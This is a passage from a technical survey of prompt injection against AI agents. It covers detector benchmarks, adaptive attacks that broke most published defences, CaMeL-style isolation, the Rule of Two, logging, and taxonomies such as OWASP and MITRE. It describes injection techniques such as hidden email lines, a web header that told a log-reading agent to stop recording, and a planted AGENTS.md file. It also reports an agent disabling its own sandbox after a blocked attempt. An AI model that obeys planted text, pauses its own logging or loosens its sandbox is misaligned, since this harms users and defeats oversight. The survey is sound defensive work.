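| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that only reported a password update. It did best on BIPIA, probably because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. That data also contained most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard was no better at finding those attacks inside tool results (52.1%) than attacks it had never seen (55.8%). Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. It was trained on agent-style text that, as far as Liu could find, did not overlap with the tests.

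This weakens the claim that nothing distinguishes an injection from ordinary text. Instructions may have no special syntax, but a planted one often looks out of place in a bank record or a product name, and a detector trained on similar material can learn to spot it. It also means that a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a detector will do elsewhere.

None of these tests shows that a detector reaches the false alarm rates a large company would need. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench results, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million documents. Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, but with only 1,533 harmless results in τ-bench, their true rates could still be about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm, and those documents should come from the company's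 own systems.

Detectors for agents that browse the web also perform unevenly. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, caught more than 90% of some kinds of malicious text and none of others. Two other methods missed almost everything. When the researchers combined detectors and flagged any text that at least one of them caught, the number of false alarms was nearly the sum of the detectors' separate totals, because they made mistakes on different texts. Requiring several detectors to agree would remove many of those false alarms, but it would also miss attacks that only one of them can recognise.

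Most of the detectors Liu tested are small models, since they have to read everything an agent reads. Larger models may make fewer mistakes. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) studied injections on phishing sites that target the language models used to detect phishing. Stronger defences against injection did not materially increase false alarms on harmless websites when the models were capable, but the defences were less practical with weaker models. Cost is an obstacle to running a strong model on a million documents a day, though it would fall if the company checked only text from outside.

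All of Liu's attacks came from published collections, and an attacker who tuned the text against a particular detector would evade it more often, so the detection rates are upper limits. Changing the subject of the text may be enough to avoid detection. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly all attacks in most kinds of text but only 43.5% of those in text about programming.

Evasion is still not easy. In Microsoft's public LLMail-Inject contest, more than 800 people tried to attack an email assistant protected by several defences. To succeed fully, an entry had to be retrieved, get past the defence and make the assistant call a tool with the right recipient and content. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) counts full success in 0.8% of entries in the first phase and 0.3% in the second. These rates are low for a single email but less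 reassuring if an attacker can send hundreds.

### Who wrote the text, and for whom

"Send the auditors our latest contracts" is a normal request when a finance director writes it to an employee, but an attack when a stranger writes it in the hope that an assistant will obey. A classifier that receives only the words cannot distinguish the two with certainty. Ravia makes this point about the EchoLeak email, whose instructions could easily pass as meant for its human recipient, and considers detection difficult but not impossible.

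Remote-control software has the same ambiguity, and security teams already have to ask who installed such a program and what it is doing.

Whether a piece of text is an attack depends as much on its intended reader as on its author. Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at Check Point, told Clubic about a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Every request to a website carries headers, which are short technical fields that the server may record, and some accept free text. The attackers used a header to tell the agent not to log activity from a certain network address for the next ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and the attack went unrecorded. A final message told the agent to go back to normal.

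The web server just stored the header as text, and a person reading it would have found it absurd. It became dangerous because a model read it and could act on it. An agent that reads logs doesn't need permission to stop recording them, and without that permission this one could only have written a misleading summary. Merveille named neither the company nor the attackers, and Check Point sells protection against this kind of attack, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often such attacks happen.

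Payloads that look like ordinary traffic are a problem mainly for detectors that see text without its context. The mail system has the sender's address, and the assistant's program can tell the employee's words apart from other text. Liu tested whether part of this context helps by giving two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool result and asking them whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. With false alarms held at 1%, the models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors.

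Liu also gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small detector that can accept it, and its false alarms on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it. Neither experiment fully tests the idea, because both gave the detector the user's wishes but not the identity of the document's author.

François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told Clubic that the company computes a fingerprint of each message to its defensive agents, to make sure that nobody has altered it on the way. A matching fingerprint shows that the message is the one its author sent, but the agent still needs a rule about which authors may give it orders.

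### Approved programs and valid credentials

A hijacked assistant acts under the employee's identity. Microsoft notes that if an injection makes an assistant send phishing links to colleagues, the messages will pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the employee's account.

Attackers who are already inside a network can also hide their activity behind AI applications. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports two such cases from Elastic. On a Windows computer, an intruder with remote access used Claude Code to prepare tools and open a concealed connection to an outside server. On a Mac, commands issued through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords.

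The attackers already had access in both cases, so neither shows a prompt injection or a flaw in the applications, but both show how the activity looks from outside. Elastic's Mike Nichols says that when an attacker is behind an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". According to DQ Channels, security teams therefore get too many alerts if they block everything unusual that an AI application does, and miss attacks if they trust approved applications.

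This is the base-rate problem again, and the number of harmless but odd-looking events is growing. In a summary of its threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as manual activity does. Elsewhere, CrowdStrike makes a different claim, that leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads from people. Either way, investigators have more agent activity to sort through.

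But conventional intruders blend in too. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, after a steady rise from 51% in 2020, according to its *2026 Global Threat Report*. ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* cites the security company Bitdefender's finding that 84% of major attacks used legitimate tools. Using valid credentials and approved programs therefore doesn't by itself make an attack a new kind of threat, since most recent intrusions do the same.

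The 82% figure also counts attacks that CrowdStrike detected, so it shows that defenders can find intruders who use no malware, but not how many they miss. In one case, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access through Microsoft's Quick Assist. Within three minutes, the group had downloaded a common file-transfer program, but the firm's firewall blocked the program's connection. The group switched to Google Drive and began copying files about a minute later. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the theft was complete. Each tool was legitimate, but few employees would use all three in that order within a few minutes.

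The same approach can work for agents that run on a company's own computers. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* advises defenders to watch for outcomes, such as access to credentials, connections to unusual destinations and new programs that start automatically, and not to exempt an AI tool just because the company has approved it. Elastic also investigated a Mac on which command shells started by Claude Code had opened tunnels to outside services and installed a program that starts automatically. Claude Code looked trustworthy, but the endpoint software recorded what the shells did.

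Outcome rules need a record of the outcome, and for a cloud assistant like Copilot that record may exist only on the provider's servers. These rules also work best for actions that are rare in normal use. An office worker seldom has a reason to dump a computer's saved passwords, so an alert for that is usually worth reading. But sending a contract to an outside address is routine in many jobs. If the hidden line in the supplier's email caused the office assistant to send one, the mail log would show an ordinary message. To recognise the theft, a defender would also need to know that the employee had asked only about laptops.

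## What limits these attacks, and which malware defences still help

A developer who can't rely on a detector to find the hidden line in the supplier's email can still make the model less likely to follow it, or restrict what the assistant can do if the model does. Most published attempts to make models resist such instructions have failed against determined attackers. Restricting what the assistant can do has worked better so far, but it also prevents some useful work.

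### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting alters untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions at Microsoft:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a special character, so the supplier's email might begin "The^laptops^arrive^on^Friday".
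- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents with a simple attack telling the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without spotlighting, the attack worked at least half the time. Of the spotlighting methods, delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to 0%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can add them to the attack.

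Google adapted spotlighting for Gemini by inserting a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions. If so, spotlighting may work more by garbling familiar attack phrases than by teaching the model which text to distrust.

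### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI currently ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this order into a rule. The model starts with every possible reply, and each source in turn narrows the choice. Let B be the replies still allowed and C the replies that fit the next source's instructions:

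- If some replies are in both B and C, the model keeps only those.
- If none are, the model ignores that source's conflicting instructions and keeps B.

Suppose the office assistant's developer has banned messages to outside addresses. The hidden line in the supplier's email asks for such a message, so the model should ignore it because no allowed reply could satisfy it. Without the ban, the assistant could both send the IT team its note and forward the contracts, so the rule as written would not exclude the attack. Training against prompt injection therefore has to reward the model for ignoring any planted task, whether or not it conflicts with other instructions.

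Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, then paid 127 people to attack it and refine their attempts. The attackers broke 36.2% of the tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered this to 7.1%. The training slightly reduced the model's scores for chat quality and user preference. When they trained another model to attack the trained one, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

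The ranking also depends on the program labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training makes a model more obedient to anything with a privileged label. The AGENTS.md file planted in a Downloads folder received this kind of trust.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tuned to a particular defence, on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier tests using fixed lists of known attacks had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

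Each attack repeated a loop of proposing a text, trying it, scoring the result and revising the text. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

1. A program used the model's internal calculations to work out which words to change.
2. Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model to write better texts.
3. A search program kept the most successful texts and had a model rewrite them.
4. More than 500 people competed to break the defences by hand.

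For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work.

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
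| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

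Many successful texts contained no obvious attack. Some presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. One described a company policy that required deleting a certain file to reschedule a meeting. The detectors could not flag such text without also flagging many harmless documents.

The results are strong evidence that a defence's success against a fixed list of attacks does not show how it will fare against someone who studies it. They are weaker evidence of how often real attacks succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave their search program the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger who emails the office assistant sees neither the scores nor the reply. Nasr and colleagues also describe the spotlighting they tested as using delimiters. Hines and colleagues had already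 advised against that version, so the result is less informative about datamarking and encoding.

On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every scenario. Automated tests alone would therefore have made these defences look safer than they were.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails because attackers move on to new ones. They said that in image recognition, training has produced real resistance only when researchers generate new attacks throughout it. OpenAI has since done this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against several defending models at once. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and was rewarded when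 its text worked. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

GPT-Red began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, and later learned to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. On harder attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attempts.

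Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's models in November. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the model to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. Recognising danger would not help the model here, so the test measured only whether it would do something the user had not asked for. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario, shared notes and together made as many as 320 attempts.

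| Target model | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts | Scenarios lost within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open model) | 99% | 99% |

The attacking agents in this table ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every scenario for 150 attempts. Better models therefore help both attackers and defenders, and a company that keeps an older model may face attackers using a newer one.

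Google had switched off the protections it runs outside the model for these tests. In a smaller test with those protections on, a version of the attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests used different tasks and attackers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the protections helped.

Kurakin and colleagues write that automated attacks relying on a model's internal calculations are less effective against large, recent models. They cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) as evidence. That paper adapted two older jailbreaking methods to agents with tools.

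Code outside the model worked better than defences that relied on the model in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), where an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, filtering for a few known secrets is easier than recognising any confidential contract.

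### CaMeL and the laptop request

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, applies the same principle to an agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

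For the employee's request to find the delivery date and tell the IT team, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program:

```
passages = search_files("laptop delivery date")
supplier = quarantined_model("Who supplies the laptops?", passages)
email = latest_email(sender=supplier)
date = quarantined_model("When do the laptops arrive?", email)
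send_message(to="IT team", text=date)
```

2. The interpreter runs the file search and stores the passages under the name "passages". The privileged model does not see them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the supplier's name, and the interpreter fetches the supplier's email, including the hidden line.
4. The quarantined model reads the email to find the date. It may follow the hidden line, but it cannot search for contracts or send anything. The most it can do is return a wrong answer.
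5. The interpreter labels the date as coming from an outsider's email, and also records who may read it.
6. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks it against the company's policy. The recipient comes from the employee's request and the IT team may read the date, so it sends the note.

The hidden line fails because the program contains no step that looks for contracts, and nothing in an email can add one.

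The labels are needed when the planned steps are right but the data is false. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the company's lawyer, and an attacker has forged a recent email giving a new address for the lawyer. The program would fetch that address and try to send the contract there, but the interpreter would have labelled the address as coming from an untrusted message. A policy could then stop the program from sending it or require the employee's approval.

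CaMeL does not check whether the supplier's date is true or protect an employee from a misleading summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists further gaps. CaMeL treats the employee's own message as trusted, even if the employee has pasted in an attacker's text. Its creators also demonstrated two ways to leak private data indirectly, one of which uses errors that the attacker causes.

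Some ordinary requests do not fit the design, such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", because the outsider's text has to determine the actions. CaMeL asks the employee to approve those actions, which brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results, in which an agent using OpenAI's o3 model and CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. The agent with CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before seeing any tool output, so it needs to know in advance what format each tool returns.

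CaMeL still lowers task completion with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended work where the next step often depends on what the agent finds. *DRIFT* presents a competing defence, but the result fits CaMeL's design, which requires a plan in advance. The benchmark's paper, *AgentDyn* (2026), notes that agents in such tasks also tend to stop and ask for confirmation.

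How much CaMeL limits an assistant therefore depends on its job. An assistant that answers the same few kinds of request could use CaMeL with little loss, while a coding agent that has to revise its plan after each error message would struggle.

### What the 2026 successors add

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Suppose the office assistant hands its messages to a second agent, and both use CaMeL. The first agent puts the supplier's words, including the hidden line, into a request to the second. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its trusted user, so the hidden line becomes an instruction.

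Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents. An employee asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but a line planted in the applicant database told the system to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. The third received the planted line in its instructions and added the email to its plan.

Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for anything that came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model cannot read the tool channel, and the interpreter enforces the separation. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The rate for GPT-5.5 was also 0.0% with neither defence, so the attacks were too weak to test multi-CaMeL properly, and its design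 is better evidence of its security than its score.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan's program could take and tests the map against rules about the order of events, such as "a person must approve a message before it leaves the company". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan. This could save an assistant from doing an hour's work before a policy blocks the last step. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject safe plans.

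*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model writes the whole plan, with branches for what might appear on screen, and a quarantined model describes the screenshots. The program stops if a separate check finds signs of an attack.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A developer can limit an assistant without building all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The last two columns apply these patterns to the office assistant.

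| Pattern | How it works | Use in the office assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | It opens the supplier's latest email for the employee to read | The employee has to find the date and write to the IT team |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | It plans to read one email and send one message to the IT team | The email can change what the message says |
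| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a very limited answer | Each call answers yes or no to whether an email mentions the delivery | An email can get itself included wrongly |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted data only by name, while a model without tools reads it | The first model tells the program to send "the date" without seeing it | The date can be false |
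| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives | CaMeL's five-line program | The date can be false |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's message once it has produced a query | Text that the employee pasted in cannot affect the final reply | It can still affect the query |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is easier to apply. It says an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it or some other reliable check should validate its actions.

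Meta's rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting files or approving an invoice. The rule is useful in a design review because a developer can apply it without predicting any particular attack. It does not make every pair of properties safe, since an assistant without access to private data could still send a false message.

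### Malware defences against a hijacked agent

**Signatures** work poorly against prompt injection because an attacker can easily reword the injection. They can still catch a known malicious package that a hijacked agent tries to install, but not new ones like the tools Hu and colleagues generated.

EDR is useful when the agent runs on a company computer, because it records the agent's commands whether a person or a planted document prompted them. It has little to record when the agent runs on a provider's servers, as in EchoLeak, and it can't detect that an ordinary-looking email has the wrong contract attached.

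**Sandboxes** still work well against these attacks because they restrict what a program can do, whatever text led to it. If a hijacked coding agent runs a harmful command in a sandbox with no access to login keys, the command can't steal them. The agent must not be able to change the restrictions, as Cursor's agent did when it disabled its own sandbox after a blocked attempt. The sandbox should also hold no powerful credentials like those BeyondTrust exploited in Amazon's AgentCore. A sandbox around the office assistant's code would not protect the mailbox that the assistant reaches through an approved tool.

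**Outbound network limits** also work without understanding the text. A company can allow an agent to contact only the addresses its job requires, so a hijacked agent cannot send files to an unknown server. The list has to be short, and no service on it should let the agent reach other addresses, as approved services did in EchoLeak and the Hugging Face incident. When a provider runs the agent, the agent's traffic may never cross the company's firewall, so the provider has to enforce the limit. For the office assistant, the equivalent is a messaging tool that accepts only colleagues' addresses.

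**Least privilege** means giving each program only the access it needs. It reduces the damage from an injection but does not stop one. AgentCorruption shows the risk of granting too much access, since one agent's default role gave access to every other agent in the account. Developers can also narrow an agent's access for each task. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against rules that a model writes for the task.

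Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to persuade Progent's rule-writing model to loosen the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. This was one hand-written attack on a weak model, so it is modest evidence that Progent would resist a skilled attacker. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

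**Credential rotation**, or replacing passwords, keys and tokens, helps after an attacker has copied them. It would have ended one attacker's three-week use of a victim's AI service key. It does not help while the agent itself remains hijacked, because the agent will receive the new credentials too. A company should therefore first remove the planted text, including any note in the agent's memory, and then replace every credential the agent could reach.

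**Backups** can undo deletions and encryption by a hijacked agent, as they can with ransomware, provided the agent cannot reach the backups. They cannot make a leaked contract secret again. A company also needs dated copies of the agent's memory and document store, which ordinary file backups may leave out. Restoring the latest copy could bring back a poisoned note, so staff need to know when the note first appeared.

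**Patching** fixes flaws in the software around the model, as it did for EchoLeak and AgentCore. No patch removes a model's tendency to act on the text it reads. A newer model may resist attacks better, but the company should repeat its own tests after each update. Patching matters even more against attackers who run their own agents, because they often break in through ordinary software flaws, as in the breach of the Mexican agencies.

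Of the malware defences, sandboxes and network limits transfer best because they restrict actions, and a hijacked agent still has to act through software. They are weak against harmful actions that the agent's job allows, such as sending the wrong document to a permitted recipient.

### What an agent's logs must record

If the office assistant does forward the contracts, the mail log will not explain why. An investigator needs records from the program around the model:

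- the employee's request, the employee's identity and a number linking every later step to that request
- the exact input to the model at each step, with the source of each part, including instruction files, tool descriptions and notes from memory
- every tool call as the program carried it out, with its inputs, result, time and the account it used
- every approval, including what the person saw on the screen or which rule allowed the action automatically
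- every change to the agent's memory, settings or permissions
- the version of the model and its settings

With these records, the investigator could work backwards. The tool call shows that the assistant sent the contracts, and its number leads to a request that mentions only laptops. The input just before the search for contracts contains the supplier's email with the hidden line. Because a model's output can vary, the investigator can then run the saved input several times with the line and several times without it. If the model searches for contracts only when the line is there, that is strong evidence that the line caused the search.

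The program should write the log directly rather than reconstruct it from the conversation. In the attack by Choi and colleagues on coding agents, the conversation contained a forged record of a tool call. The model's own reasoning is also not a reliable explanation of its actions. Wallace and colleagues show a case in which GPT-Red planted fake reasoning in a search result and the target model referred to it as its own.

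The agent must also be unable to edit or pause its log. In the case Check Point described, an attacker's text alone made an agent pause the logging. Keeping the log on a separate system that only accepts new entries would prevent this.

Complete logs contain copies of private emails and contracts, so they are also a target for attackers. A company can limit who reads them and delete most of them after a fixed period, but a note planted in the model's memory may cause harm months later. The company should therefore keep a record of when each note appeared, and of the text the model had read beforehand, for as long as the note exists.

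For a cloud assistant, most of this information is on the provider's servers, so customers should check before buying whether they can export the full inputs and tool calls. A network gateway that reads only tool names is a poor substitute, because it cannot show which contract the assistant sent or to whom.

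## Whether this is a separate threat layer

An investigator who wants to know why an assistant forwarded a contract needs the text that the model read, and conventional security tools do not keep it. Some security companies go further and place prompt attacks in a layer of their own. Obsidian Security, for example, writes that prompt injection operates at "the semantic layer, not the network or application layer". The full argument runs roughly like this:

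1. The flaw lies in the model, which has no reliable boundary between instructions and data.
2. The payload is language, so there is no malicious program to find.
3. Tools that monitor endpoints do not see the attack.
4. The usual fixes, such as patches and signatures, fail.
5. Prompt attacks therefore need their own categories, records and controls.

The conclusion's three recommendations can be adopted separately. For example, a company could record model inputs and send them to its existing monitoring system without deciding that it faces a new class of threat.

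The premises also hold for only some attacks. The first explains why a hidden line in an email can work, but it does not apply to GTG-1002, the espionage group whose agent did what its operators wanted. The third depends on where the agent runs. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) introduces a tool that maps the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a user's computer. Local agents create such files much as other applications do, and defenders can inspect them. NVIDIA recommends endpoint security tools to protect AGENTS.md files from tampering. Endpoint software can inspect much less when the assistant runs on a provider's servers, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does.

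### Layers, entry routes and kinds of malware

A layer is a part of a system that works by its own rules and exchanges data with the parts around it. Defenders can usually monitor a layer and set limits there without knowing much about the others. For example, a firewall can block a connection to a certain address no matter which program tries to open it.

An entry route is the way an attacker first gets in, such as a phishing email or a stolen login. A kind of malware is a class of harmful program, such as ransomware, defined by what it does or how it spreads. One incident can involve both, as well as a layer where the attack takes effect. When an attacker planted an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder, the entry route was probably a web page, the file's instructions took effect in the model's context window, and the package the file named was malware.

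The model and its context window meet part of the definition of a layer. They have their own rules, since the model predicts tokens from everything in the window, and they fail in their own way. A developer can also record all input and output. But training and detectors only reduce how often an attack works. The limits that hold regardless of what the attacker writes are enforced by the program around the model.

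Employees have a similar weakness. Phishing exploits the way people read messages, and no patch can fix that, so companies train their staff and limit what one person can approve. Security teams normally treat phishing as an entry route. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever Security's researchers compare an agent that follows a planted file to a browser that displays a phishing page, because both are working as designed.

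### How the main frameworks divide the field

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of web application risks, has one list for LLM applications and another for agents. The current LLM list is OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

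1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The list mixes causes with consequences. If the office assistant forwards the contracts, prompt injection is the cause, excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or unsupervised decisions) makes the harm possible, and information disclosure is the result.

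Practitioners rank prompt injection first among LLM risks, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if serious criminals rarely tried it. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says that experts and incident records agree most clearly on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Excessive agency is largely a matter of permissions, which security teams have managed for decades.

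The OWASP GenAI Security Project published its list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The categories include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning. John Sotiropoulos, who helped lead the work, spoke of "a fundamentally new threshold of security challenges". A separate list is weak evidence of a separate threat layer, though, since OWASP also keeps lists for mobile apps and APIs.

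MITRE's two catalogues sort attacks by the attacker's goals (tactics) and methods (techniques). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created ATLAS because conventional models, though essential, "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI". ATLAS now has monthly releases, so its details change quickly.

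The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise attacks on. This suggests that attackers of AI systems mostly share other intruders' goals but differ in their methods.

ATT&CK now includes prompt injection. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, dated 13 October 2026, added AI-related techniques and an entry for the breach of the Mexican agencies. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the new version, shows separate techniques for direct and indirect prompt injection. MITRE placed both under Execution, the existing tactic for running an attacker's code, instead of creating a new one.

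The two catalogues are not always in sync. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). ATLAS's July release still listed Defense Evasion, with a link to the identifier that now belongs to Stealth.

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead classifies attacks on AI systems by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it separates attacks by a person who prompts the model from indirect injection through material the model reads. It provides a vocabulary for attacks on models and does not cover how an intruder moves through a company's network.

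Researchers' own labels are less consistent than any of these. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected attacks from 932 papers and found one well-known jailbreaking method under 29 different names.

### The AGENTS.md case under each framework

The table classifies four steps of the attack on Codex. The matches are judgements, and some are loose.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OWASP list for LLM applications | OWASP list for agents |
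|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page probably leaves the file in the Downloads folder | Drive-by Compromise | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | No clear match | No clear match |
| Codex treats the file as the developer's instructions | Indirect Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| Codex adds a tool server to its own settings | Event Triggered Execution | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Excessive agency | Tool misuse |
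| Codex installs the malicious package | Supply Chain Compromise or User Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Supply chain risks | Unexpected code execution |

NIST's taxonomy has an obvious category only for Codex following the file's instructions, which is indirect prompt injection. The package is ordinary malicious software, which is outside the taxonomy's scope.

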